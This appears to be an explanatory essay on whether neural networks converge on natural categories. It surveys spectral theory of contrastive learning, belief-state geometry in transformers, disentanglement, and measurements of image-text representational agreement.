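To find a singular value, give each sound a score and calculate the average score of the sounds that accompany each image. If barks and meows score +1 and hums and horns score −1, the average for dogs is 0.7 + 0.2 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.8. It is also 0.8 for cats, and it is −0.8 for cars and trucks. The averages follow the same pattern as the scores but are 0.8 times the size, so this pattern is a singular function and 0.8 is its singular value. The other patterns work in the same way:

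| Feature | Bark | Meow | Hum | Horn | Singular value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal or vehicle | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Dog or cat | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 |
| Car or truck | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 |

A network with room for two features beyond the constant will use them to distinguish animals from vehicles and dogs from cats. It will give cars and trucks the same embedding, as if each came with a hum 45% of the time and a horn 45% of the time. Even if the camera clearly shows the difference between a car and a truck, the network drops it because that difference barely helps to match images with sounds.

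Suppose the designer installs a better microphone, which changes the 0.5 and 0.4 in the last two rows to 0.8 and 0.1. The singular value for car or truck rises to 0.7. The network now distinguishes animals from vehicles and cars from trucks, but gives dogs and cats the same embedding. The animals, the camera, the network and the objective are the same as before, and the microphone records the same sounds from dogs and cats. The network stops distinguishing dogs from cats only because the distinction between cars and trucks has become more useful.

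The calculation is exact for the squared loss above. With InfoNCE, the ideal similarity is instead the logarithm of the ratio, as in Huh and colleagues' argument, but the order in this example stays the same. With the old microphone and very large batches, the InfoNCE loss would rise by about 0.003 if the network failed to separate cars from trucks, and by about 0.074 if it failed to separate dogs from cats. With the new microphone, failing to separate cars from trucks would raise the loss by about 0.155.

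### Do trained networks match the calculation?

Zhai and colleagues tested the theory on a small public dataset of measurements of abalone, a type of shellfish. They paired each animal with one of its 30 nearest neighbours in the data and calculated the leading 128 functions exactly. They then trained networks on the same pairs with a different objective, which pulls matching embeddings together and keeps the embedding's numbers uncorrelated. The best networks' embeddings agreed with the calculated functions at about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Making the networks larger improved the agreement up to a point and then reduced it, probably because the larger ones were harder to train.

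This is good evidence that ordinary training can get close to the calculated answer, at least on a small table of numbers. Zhai and colleagues also use the theory to argue that large networks often resemble one another because they approach the same singular functions. Huh and colleagues attribute the resemblance to a shared reality, but Zhai and colleagues point out that people choose the contexts.

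The theory extends to other objectives, though the calculation changes. *Spectral Ghost in Representation Learning* (Dai, Li and Schuurmans, 2026) describes contrastive networks, masked autoencoders and JEPAs in one spectral framework, which also covers pairs of different modalities. For networks that restore a damaged input, Zhai and colleagues derive a similar ranking that also depends on how similar the raw inputs are. Features that change many pixels rank higher as a result, which is consistent with Balestriero and LeCun's finding that reconstruction favours them.

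### Geometry that researchers derived in advance

Some researchers have derived the arrangement of a network's embeddings before measuring it. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) did this for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in artificial sequences, each generated by a simple machine that moves among a few hidden states.

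One example from Shai and colleagues is a machine that repeatedly outputs a 0, a 1 and then a random 0 or 1. An observer who doesn't know where the machine is in this cycle starts with a probability of 1/3 for each position. After seeing a 0, the observer should think there is a 2/3 chance that it was the fixed 0, so that a 1 comes next, and a 1/3 chance that it was the random digit, so that a 0 comes next. If another 0 follows, the first must have been the random digit, and the observer now knows the machine's position. Each set of three probabilities, called a *belief state*, is a point in a triangle. Shai and colleagues reasoned that a network has to keep track of the belief state to predict well, so its internal activity should contain a copy of this arrangement of points.

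For one machine with three hidden states, the belief states form a fractal. The researchers calculated this fractal and then looked for the linear projection of the network's 64-number internal activity that matched it best. They found a close copy, which emerged gradually during training and also appeared for sequences they had not used to find the projection. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled which belief state went with which sequence, so the method was not just imposing the expected shape.

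For another machine, several belief states lead to the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later symbols. Distances between belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in distances inside the network, while differences in the next-symbol prediction accounted for 31%. The network had therefore learned distinctions that were not needed for predicting the next symbol.

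Finding a fractal somewhere in 64 numbers shows only that the network keeps the information. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) also predicted how many dimensions of the network's activity that information would take up. They ran five small machines in parallel and combined their outputs into a single symbol, so nothing in the data showed that there were five. A network that tracked every combination of hidden states would need 242 dimensions, while one that tracked each machine separately would need 2 per machine, or 10 in all. After training, 11 dimensions contained 95% of the variance, and the directions for different machines were close to perpendicular.

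The researchers then added noise that made separate tracking less accurate. The networks' activity still shrank to about 10 dimensions early in training and expanded only later. Recurrent networks, an older design, showed the same pattern less consistently. The data and the objective determine the best solution, but they do not determine what a network has learned if its training stops early. They also do not fully determine the form of the solution. Shai and colleagues (2024) mention a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts one of the test sequences perfectly, but its activity does not contain the belief states in the simple linear form found in trained networks.

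Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, made a similar derivation for natural text. Language models arrange the months of the year in a circle. Karkada and colleagues trace this to a symmetry in the data, which is that how often two months appear near each other in text depends almost entirely on the number of months between them. For any data with this symmetry, the leading functions are waves. The largest component of the embedding rises and falls once a year, and its two parts, a sine and a cosine, place the months on a circle. Faster waves add smaller ripples. If the association between months fades exponentially with the time between them, the strength of the wave with *n* cycles a year is

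$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}}$$

where σ sets how slowly the association fades. The same method predicts an open, rippled curve for historical years. Both predictions closely matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal activity of a large language model.

Karkada and colleagues then deleted all the information about which months appear near each other, but the months still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are also seasonal, and their associations with the months were enough to rebuild the circle. To predict or prevent it, a designer would therefore have to consider far more of the data than the months.

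These predictions are impressive, but none is about sensor data. The sequences came from machines with known rules, and the text was written by people who already divide the year into months.

### Can designers do the calculation for real sensors?

The example with four images needs a table of 16 probabilities. Nobody can write down the equivalent table for a real camera's images and a microphone's recordings, because the camera almost never produces the same image twice. Shai and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with belief states, which become intractable to calculate for realistic data. Their 2024 experiments used machines with three to five hidden states.

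Defenders reply that the table is unnecessary. The squared loss uses only averages over matching and non-matching pairs, which can be estimated from a sample of recordings. *On the Generalization of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2023) shows that contrastive training on images and text likewise finds the leading terms of a table of co-occurrences that is far too large to work with directly. Lin and Mei (2025), in *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics*, bound the error for contrastive learning from altered copies of images. One part of their bound shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times as much data halves it. The rest depends on how well the chosen type of encoder can represent the ideal solution, and more data does not reduce it.

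But estimating the functions this way means training a network, which the designer hoped to avoid. The reply is more convincing when a less demanding calculation is enough. A companion work, *Contextures: The Mechanism of Representation Learning* (2025), notes that estimating only the singular values does not require training an encoder on the whole dataset. A designer could use a small pilot recording to estimate how many features two sensors share strongly. Known symmetries might also help. If the link between two readings from a rotating scanner depended only on the angle between them, the designer could use Karkada and colleagues' argument to predict a circle without any table.

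### Functions without names

The singular functions in the example correspond to familiar words because the table contains only four clearly distinct kinds of image, but in real data they often do not. *CLEAR* (2026), which applies the same decomposition to the images and text in a recommendation system, notes that each direction typically mixes several meanings with noise. A designer could calculate the leading function for a driving dataset exactly and still not know whether it was related to pedestrians.

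Dai and colleagues' theory suggests that this need not matter to someone who only wants to use the embedding. If a later task depends only on what the paired inputs share, a linear readout of the full set of functions can perform it, whatever the functions mean. In practice, though, a network keeps only the leading functions. In the example with the old microphone, no readout could separate cars from trucks. Properties that only one sensor detects, such as a car's colour, do not appear in any of the functions.

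A designer can also begin with a named category and calculate how well the training pairs support it. Zhai and colleagues define a measure of this called *compatibility*, which runs from 0 to 1. It breaks the category down into singular functions and takes a weighted root-mean-square of their singular values. With the old microphone, one third of the variance in "dog or not" comes from animal or vehicle and two thirds from dog or cat. The compatibility is therefore

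$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}(0.8)^2 + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.5)^2} \approx 0.62$$

For "car or truck" it is only 0.1. A designer could use this to see that a network will not learn an important distinction from a pair of sensors. But it works only for categories the designer thinks to check, so it would not reveal unexpected ones.

### A subspace without fixed axes or distances

The loss depends only on the dot products between image and sound embeddings. A network can therefore replace its features with mixtures of them, as long as both encoders change to match. For example, it might output the sum and difference of two numbers, one for animal or vehicle and one for dog or cat, instead of the numbers themselves. The theory determines the *subspace*, meaning the set of all such mixtures, but not which mixture each number represents.

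Varıcı and colleagues show how to recover the original features from a finished network. The method first rescales the network's outputs so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then measures, from the paired data, how strongly the outputs are linked with themselves and with one another. If the network had mixed the two features equally, the result would be

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.445 & 0.195 \\ 0.195 & 0.445 \end{pmatrix}$$

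The eigenvalues of this matrix are 0.64 and 0.25, the squares of 0.8 and 0.5, and its eigenvectors show how to undo the mixing. Varıcı and colleagues also built the ordering into training. On artificial data with known functions, each with a mean square of 1, they recovered the first three functions with a mean squared error of 0.07 and the first five with an error of 0.11. With VICReg, another common objective, the errors were 0.29 and 1.00.

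Distances are a bigger problem for predicting categories, because they depend on how the network scales its features, as in the four-clip example. One objective that Zhai and colleagues analyse forces both features to have the same variance. With the old microphone, equal variance puts the dog 2.83 from the cat but only 2.45 from the car, so the dog's nearest neighbours are vehicles. If each feature is scaled by its singular value, the dog is 1.41 from the cat and 1.75 from the car, so it is closer to the other animal. A designer can calculate either result, but only after working out how the objective scales the features.

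The axes also cannot be recovered when two singular values are equal. Suppose a mid-quality microphone gives the probabilities for hum and horn as 0.7 and 0.2. The dog-or-cat and car-or-truck axes then both have a singular value of 0.5. A network with room for only one axis could learn either and reach the same loss. It could also learn an equal mixture, which gives dogs and cars one value and cats and trucks another. People have no word for that grouping, but nothing in the data or the objective favours it or rules it out. Which axis the network learns would therefore depend on its random starting weights and the details of its training.

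## The view that categories depend on sensors, design and chance

People who think that categories depend on sensors, design and chance expect real training to leave many choices open, as happens when two singular values are equal. They accept that networks often agree, but they attribute this to similar data, equipment and tasks. If any of these changed, the networks might stop agreeing.

In *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, posted in May 2026, Jan Kulveit explains the idea with an analogy from biology. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have very different ancestors but nearly the same shape, because they all needed to swim fast without wasting energy. Biologists call this convergent evolution. The shape also depends on having a backbone, and squid, which hunt in the same water without one, look nothing like sharks. Kulveit similarly expects learners to converge on concepts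 when they have similar data, pressures and goals and only a limited range of solutions would work, but the concepts they converge on can still depend on their design.

Some pressures affect every learner. Computation costs energy, for example, so it pays to compress. An apple described atom by atom has about 10<sup>25</sup> degrees of freedom, but a few numbers, such as its position and momentum, are often enough. Kulveit therefore expects almost any learner to have a concept of bodies in space. To illustrate how other concepts require more common ground, he imagines aliens arriving on Earth:

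| What the aliens share with people | Concepts they would probably share |
|---|---|
| The same physics | Arithmetic, geometry, cause and effect, approximate objects |
| Also a similar size and similar activities | Solid objects, liquids, containers, paths, tools |
| Also the study of Earth or of human data | Apples, chairs, money, promises |

Kulveit expects agents that rely mainly on sonar or smell to learn different abstractions from agents that rely on vision. For example, a glass door returns an echo much as a wall does, but in a picture it can look like an open doorway. So a network trained on sonar might group the door with walls, while one trained on pictures might group it with open doorways.

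### The same argument from animal senses

Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) make a similar case from neuroscience in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*. An organism's *Umwelt* is the part of the world it can sense, understand and act on. Bees, for example, cannot see red, but they can see ultraviolet markings on flowers that are invisible to people. Bosch and colleagues argue that an animal's senses, body, goals, energy supply and surroundings together shape its representations, and that architecture, data and training objective do the same for a network. The resulting representations are compromises. For example, people would need a brain about ten times as large to see their whole field of view as sharply as its centre.

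Huh and colleagues expect capable systems to converge on one best model of the world, which suggests that the remaining differences are mostly errors. Bosch and colleagues expect many differences to be systematic and to suit each system's circumstances. They point out that mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor while people have three, and that migratory birds can sense the Earth's magnetic field. They also cite differences between networks that start from different random weights. Those differences are weaker support for their hypothesis and better evidence for the role of chance, because networks in identical circumstances have nothing different to adapt to.

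Bosch and colleagues accept that some concepts may be universal. Sight, touch, whiskers and echolocation can all reveal a solid object that blocks the way, so every animal may represent such objects. Bosch's group disagrees with Huh and colleagues about how common and important these shared representations are. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an earlier post, goes further and attributes convergence almost entirely to similarities between the learners.

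The answer may depend on the type of concept. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay about artificial general intelligence, argues that a very capable system would probably keep everyday concepts such as "dog" close to the human versions, because there may be no better way to predict what people call a dog. The system would be more likely to invent unfamiliar concepts in physics and mathematics, or for specialised tasks, just as people need the concept of a pawn only because chess exists.

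### Image classifiers trained at several resolutions

Kulveit's main example of how categories depend on design comes from image classifiers. Ordinary classifiers agree with people about most photographs, but an attacker can often change a classifier's answer by altering the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. These altered images, called *adversarial examples*, show that a network's category "apple" can match the human one on natural photographs but differ from it on other images.

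Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, tried to bring the two closer. They made copies of each image at four resolutions, from 32 pixels across down to 4, added noise and small random shifts, and had the network classify all four copies together. They then searched for changes to an image that would make the network give a particular wrong answer. With an ordinary classifier, this search usually produces something that looks like noise. With the new one, the search turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and using the white of the cloud as snow, turned an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and spiky, and split a pear into two apples by adding an edge. Kulveit concludes that networks trained on internet images converge on human-like categories of mountains and elephants, but only if their design links different scales.

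Later tests weaken this conclusion. Those intelligible changes were large, altering pixels by up to half their full range. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also reported good resistance to changes of at most 3% of the range, in a system that combined the four resolutions with votes from the network's intermediate layers. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the original tests had used too weak an attack. The system's randomness and its way of combining votes made it hard to calculate which way to change the pixels. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed their changes on a version that averaged the votes, then tried them on the full system. Its accuracy under attack fell from 62% to 11% on a ten-class task, and from 48% to 14% on a hundred-class task. Some of the successful changes made sense to a person,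 such as one that made a cat more like a dog, but others did not.

The intelligible images may also result more from the search method than from the network's categories. Fort and Lakshminarayanan produced recognisable pictures from ordinary classifiers, without retraining them, by combining image changes at several resolutions and adding noise and random shifts. A search through a network with stacked inputs also combines changes at several resolutions, so it might produce intelligible pictures even if stacking had not made the network's categories more human. The experiments support Kulveit's broader point that agreement on ordinary inputs can break down under pressure. But these classifiers learned from labelled photographs, so they provide only indirect evidence about networks trained on unlabelled sensor data.

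### Rotating the causes of the data

A mathematical argument shows that some choices remain open however much data a network has. Imagine a program that draws balls of varying size and brightness. Let *z*<sub>1</sub> be the size and *z*<sub>2</sub> the brightness, measured so that both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They are independent and each follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), so the probability density of a given combination is

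$$p(z_1,z_2)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\exp\left(-\frac{z_1^2+z_2^2}{2}\right)$$

This depends only on the distance from the point (0, 0), so rotating the axes does not change it. A rotation of 45 degrees, with one axis flipped, gives two new variables:

$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

The mixtures *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub> are also independent, and each follows the same bell curve. *u*<sub>1</sub> is high for large, bright balls, and *u*<sub>2</sub> is high for large, dark ones. A second program could choose *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub> at random, convert them to a size and a brightness, and draw the ball, and it would produce the same pictures as the first program, with the same frequencies. The pictures alone therefore give no reason to prefer size and brightness to the two mixtures.

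Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove a more general result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. A representation is *disentangled* if each of its numbers tracks one cause of the data. For any two or more independent causes with a probability density, there are infinitely many alternative sets of causes with the same distribution, in which each new cause depends on all the original ones. A representation that is disentangled for one set is entangled for the others.

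The result also holds when the causes do not follow bell curves. If two causes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a mathematician can convert each to a bell curve, apply the same 45-degree formula and convert the results back. The original values 0.9 and 0.5 then become 0.82 and 0.82. Raising only the second original value, to 0.6, changes both of the alternative causes, to 0.86 and 0.77.

No method can therefore recover the separate causes from every possible kind of unlabelled data. The network loses no information, because anyone who knows *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub> can work out the size and brightness. Rotation also preserves the distances between points, so a method that groups inputs by distance would find the same groups. Twisting the plane so that outer points turn further than inner ones also leaves the bell-shaped distribution unchanged, but it changes the distances, so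 the same method could find different groups.

Additional assumptions can resolve the ambiguity. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) lists explicit supervision (such as labels), implicit supervision and inductive biases (built-in preferences for some solutions over others). A preference for simple programs might favour size and brightness, because the second program needs an extra step before it can draw. If the causes do not follow bell curves and each sensor only adds them in fixed proportions, a standard method, independent component analysis, can separate them. Knowing the order of events or which recordings belong together can also help.

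A second sensor provides this last kind of information, but in Daunhawer and colleagues' theorem it identifies the shared causes only as a block and doesn't determine the axes within it.

Locatello and colleagues also measured how much chance mattered in practice. They trained more than 12,000 networks on seven sets of simple pictures, using six reconstruction methods with penalties meant to separate the causes. For each method they tried six penalty strengths, each with 50 random seeds, which set the starting weights and other random choices. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, and the method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The other 41% came from the random seed. They found no reliable way to identify the successful networks without labels.

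These were small networks trained on artificial pictures, so 41% is not an estimate for a modern network with several sensors. Also, the scores measured whether each number tracked a single cause, not which categories formed. Still, chance had a large effect even among networks with the same architecture, data and objective.

### Why similarity needs a preference

Even if a network recovered the true causes of its data, it would still need some basis for treating certain inputs as alike. Satosi Watanabe showed in 1969 that logic alone does not provide one. His *ugly duckling theorem* states that a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other if every possible class counts equally.

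A dog, a cat and a truck can form eight classes. One is empty, three contain one object, three contain two and one contains all three. The dog and the cat share two of these classes, the one with just those two and the one with all three. The dog and the truck also share two classes, as do the cat and the truck. With *n* objects there are 2<sup>n</sup> possible classes, and any given pair shares 2<sup>n−2</sup> of them, because each of the other objects can be in or out.

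The theorem shows that counting shared classes cannot measure similarity unless some classes count more than others. If the class containing only the dog and the cat counts three times as much as the others, those two animals score 4, while the dog and the truck still score 2. Real networks always have preferences of this kind, because their architecture and objective make some distinctions easier or more useful to learn.

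This makes the theorem a weak objection to natural abstractions, because Wentworth and other defenders favour classes that help with prediction instead of treating all classes equally. The theorem does not show whether this preference comes from the world or from the learner. In the earlier example with four images and four sounds, it came partly from each, since the dogs and cats sounded different, but a better microphone changed which distinction the network learned.

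### A concept without an address

A designer who correctly predicts that a network will learn the concept "dog" still won't know where in the network to find it. Steven Byrnes makes this argument in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, part of a series on the safety of brain-like AI. By "learning from scratch", Byrnes means that a system's outputs are useless at first and become useful only through learning. The system can start with an elaborate architecture and learning rules, but no concepts. As it learns, it builds up a huge store of unlabelled information, with the concepts somewhere inside. This is a problem for programmers who want to give the system a goal such as curing Alzheimer's disease, because before training the system has no concept of the disease for that goal to refer to.

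A concept has no fixed position in an ordinary network because the units in a fully connected layer are interchangeable. If two units swap places and keep all their connections, the network computes exactly the same function. Even a layer of ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings, and the random starting weights affect which one training produces. Le and colleagues had to use labelled pictures to find out which unit in their network responded best to faces.

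According to Byrnes, evolution has the same problem. It would favour animals that wanted many descendants, but the genome cannot attach a reward to the neurons that represent "descendants", because those neurons come to represent that concept only during the animal's life. Byrnes thinks more than 90% of the human brain learns from scratch. Many evolutionary psychologists would disagree, because they think the cortex contains evolved, specialised modules. This dispute matters less for artificial networks, since most start from random weights.

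The argument is about where in a network a concept is located, so it is compatible with natural abstractions. *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, which develops the same idea, supposes that an AI will learn a reasonably human-like concept of a tree. A designer who wanted the AI to value trees still could not say in advance where in the network that concept would be.

Designers can sometimes narrow down where a concept will form. The Meta encoder's designers, for example, decided in advance which prototypes video and sound would share. Knowing where simple features such as edges will form might also help, because more complex concepts are built from them, but researchers disagree about how much it would help.

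In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes suggests another solution, based on how goslings learn to follow their mother. About 13 to 16 hours after hatching, a crude inborn detector may respond to anything that looks roughly like a mother. Its signal trains a connection from the gosling's learned visual features to a fixed output, and then the training stops. Inborn circuits can use this output wherever the learned features are. Byrnes presents this mechanism as plausible but not established. It is only as reliable as the detector, and goslings have been known to follow boots and boxes. A probe trained on labelled examples could do a similar job in an artificial network.

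### Human instruments and the defenders' replies

Some critics argue that networks converge partly because people chose what to measure. Satellites photograph places that people found interesting, at a resolution they selected. Medical scans reflect the conditions doctors look for. Ordinary colour cameras record red, green and blue because human eyes have three types of colour receptor. Defenders of convergence can reply that combining many different datasets would remove the peculiarities of each. The critics answer that even a collection of everything people have measured would reflect human instruments and interests.

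Even if the critics are right, the categories need not be arbitrary. People invented the thermometer, yet the temperature of a gas is still approximately a natural latent. In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, a discussion with Wentworth, one participant suggests that the world might favour the evolution of similar senses, which would lead to similar concepts, but adds that this "needs further argumentation".

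One of the defenders of natural abstractions who replied to *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* doubted that it differs much from their own view, because almost every learner needs to predict well and to save time and memory. If convergence required more shared pressures than these, this defender would no longer find the natural abstraction hypothesis strong enough to be interesting. The shark example fits both views, since water resistance is a fact about the world as well as a pressure on swimmers. The views differ more clearly over learners that share the basic pressures to predict well and save resources but have different architectures. Kulveit thinks this difference could be enough to make the learners' abstractions diverge.

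Another exchange was about whether natural categories require a natural measure of distance. A sceptical reader pointed out that colours can be close together when described by their amounts of red, green and blue, but far apart when described by hue, saturation and lightness. A defender replied that information theory does not depend on such choices. The defender took points from two bell-shaped groups and distorted the space until no clusters were visible. The simplest description of the points still involved two groups, and one could still guess fairly well which group each point came from. This is a good answer about the information in the data, but many methods group a network's embeddings by distance, and the same distortion could change the categories they find.

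The defender who questioned the difference between the hypotheses expects agents with different senses to share many abstractions and to have a few of their own. In the glass door example, a network trained on sonar and one trained on video might both learn the concept of a barrier. The video network could learn it if its recordings included people walking into the glass. If they showed only the door, it would be much less likely to group the door with walls.

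## Do networks trained on different kinds of input reach the same categories?

Researchers compare a sonar network with a video network by giving both networks recordings of the same events and checking whether events with similar embeddings in one also have similar embeddings in the other. This tests for shared categories without anyone having to name them. Researchers can't compare the embeddings number by number, because they may differ in length and their axes have no common meaning.

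Most of these tests compare images with text, so some of the agreement could come from the people who wrote the text.

### Counting shared neighbours

The most common measure takes each of *n* events and finds the *k* events whose embeddings lie closest to it, first in network A and then in network B. The *mutual nearest-neighbour score* is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

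$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N^A_k(i)\cap N^B_k(i)|}{k}$$

Here *N*<sup>A</sup><sub>k</sub>(*i*) is the set of event *i*'s *k* nearest neighbours in network A, and the bars count the members of a set.

Suppose a camera and a microphone record a dog, a cat, a goose, a car and a truck. The goose looks like an animal but honks like a car horn. Each network gives each event a single number:

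| | Dog | Cat | Goose | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| Microphone network | 0 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 11 |

With *k* = 2, the neighbours are:

| Event | Nearest two by camera | Nearest two by microphone | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Cat, goose | Cat, goose | 1 |
| Cat | Dog, goose | Dog, goose | 1 |
| Goose | Cat, dog | Car, truck | 0 |
| Car | Truck, goose | Goose, truck | 1 |
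| Truck | Car, goose | Car, goose | 1 |

The score is 4/5, or 0.8. With *k* = 1, the networks agree only about the dog, the cat and the truck, so the score is 0.6. With *k* = 4, the score is always 1 because every list contains all the other events. Two unrelated networks would score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, which is 0.5 for *k* = 2, so 0.8 is only 0.3 above chance.

The score depends only on which events are neighbours. Multiplying all the microphone network's numbers by ten would not change it.

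### The original measurements

In 2024, Huh and colleagues used this score to test their hypothesis that networks are converging on one model of reality. They found that, among 78 image networks, those able to do many tasks agreed with one another more than weaker ones did. They then gave 1,024 Wikipedia pictures to image networks and the pictures' captions to language models, and compared each picture's ten neighbours with its caption's. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it agreed with the image networks.

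The highest score was about 0.16, against about 0.01 by chance. On average, fewer than two neighbours in ten matched. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference between the networks. They also found that longer captions raised the score, which makes sense if networks can match only on what both inputs contain.

Huh and colleagues first tried centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the full tables of similarities between all the inputs. They found only a weak trend, even among image networks, and chose to count neighbours instead. They argued that CKA may be too strict, since the exact similarity between an orange and Bill Gates may not matter.

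In a smaller experiment, Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur within a few pixels of each other in photographs, and separately by language models' embeddings of 20 colour words. Both arrangements resembled how people perceive colours. The first arrangement came directly from pixels, but the cameras that recorded them divide up light much as human eyes do.

### What happens with more neighbours to choose from

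With only 1,024 pictures, two networks may agree because each picture has few similar ones to be matched with. If the set contains two cars, each is likely to be the other's nearest neighbour in both networks. With millions of pictures, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose in an image network, but a caption about the same make of car in a language model, so the networks would disagree even though both matches are sensible.

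Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by keeping the same 1,024 pictures and captions as starting points but looking for their neighbours in much larger sets. For one widely used image network and one language model, the scores fell almost to zero:

| Neighbours compared | Among 1,024 items | Among 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| Ten | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| One | 0.058 | 0.001 |

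Even 0.008 is far above chance, which is less than one in a million for a set of that size. But most of the matches that remained in the larger sets were near-duplicates that the researchers' filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

A larger set makes agreement harder for any two networks, so Koepke and colleagues ran the same test on pairs of networks with the same kind of input. These pairs still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. The fall in agreement is therefore mostly specific to comparisons between images and text.

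The score for images and text stayed stable when the researchers kept *k*, the number of neighbours compared, at 1% of the items as the set grew. That is 150,000 neighbours in a set of 15 million. The networks still place a picture in the same broad group, but they place different members of that group closest to it.

Koepke and colleagues examined this more closely using labelled photographs and detailed captions written by Google's Gemini model. They measured how well image networks agreed with language networks, as a percentage of how well image networks agreed with each other. The figure was 83–92% on CKA, which mostly reflects the largest differences between inputs, but only 51–58% on a stricter measure, which ranks every pair of photographs by distance in each network and correlates the two rankings. Longer captions improved agreement only up to 100–250 words, so missing description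 alone does not explain the gap. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of network organise the same details differently.

However, the disagreement cannot lie only in the fine detail within categories. When they ranked only photographs of the same class, such as one breed of dog, agreement reached 77–85% of the image networks' level, which is higher than when they ranked all the photographs together.

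They also tested whether stronger language models still agree more with image networks. When they measured strength by reasoning tests, the trend levelled off for recent models on Huh and colleagues' 1,024 pairs of Wikipedia images and captions. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that the trend continues for newer models if the captions are clean and informative. The levelling-off may therefore be due more to Wikipedia's captions than to the models. The paper also found that agreement between images and text remains well below agreement within one modality.

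Koepke and colleagues found the same fall when they replaced the pictures with videos or sound recordings, in sets of up to 100,000. Stronger language models agreed slightly more with the video network but no more with the sound network, perhaps because the captions for the sound recordings were short.

An average score can also hide large differences between inputs. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, rotated the embeddings of four image networks to match as closely as possible, then measured how far apart the networks still placed each picture. Agreement between image and language networks was up to twice as high for the pictures that the image networks placed most consistently. Some categories may therefore be much more widely shared than others, although Hosseini and colleagues have not yet worked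 out what the consistently placed pictures have in common.

### Calibrating the scores against chance

Chance affects some measures of agreement more than others. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that size alone can make larger networks appear to agree more.

Longer embeddings can raise the CKA score of two networks even when their outputs are unrelated. If both networks output pure random noise, with 1,024 numbers for each of 1,024 inputs, their score is about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement. The neighbour score does not have this problem, because its chance level depends only on the number of neighbours compared (*k*) and the number of inputs (*n*).

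The other reason is that researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best score is more likely to be high by chance.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so that each picture had a random one. They recalculated the best match across all layers, repeated this many times and found the threshold *t* that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceeded. The calibrated score is

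$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - t}{1 - t},\,0\right)$$

If the original score were 0.16 and the threshold 0.02, for example, the calibrated score would be 0.14.

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of image and language networks, using Huh and colleagues' 1,024 pictures. CKA scores correlated with the language models' ability at 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after it, and the calibrated scores no longer rose systematically with model size. For the neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Video and text gave a similar result, although the trend appeared only with the larger video networks.

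Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker hypothesis, named after Plato's student Aristotle, that networks converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the distances between them or their overall arrangement.

### Different readings of the same agreement

Gröger and colleagues call the surviving agreement local, while Koepke and colleagues call it coarse. Their measurements are compatible, but they disagree about what ten neighbours out of 1,024 represent.

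Suppose two networks both group all dogs together but arrange the dogs within that group in completely unrelated ways. In a set of 1,024 pictures that includes 11 dogs, each dog's ten nearest neighbours are the other ten dogs in both networks, so the score for dogs is a perfect 1. A set of 15 million pictures with the same proportion of dogs contains about 160,000 of them. A dog's ten nearest neighbours in one network would then rarely include any of its ten nearest in the other, and the expected score is about 0.00006.

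Gröger and colleagues' shuffling would correctly show that the agreement in the small set is not due to chance, but not whether the networks agree about individual dogs or only about dogs in general. Koepke and colleagues' interpretation is better supported on this point because they varied the size of the set. Their result does not undermine the calibration, however, and they found the trend with model ability again when they compared 1% of the items in a set of a million.

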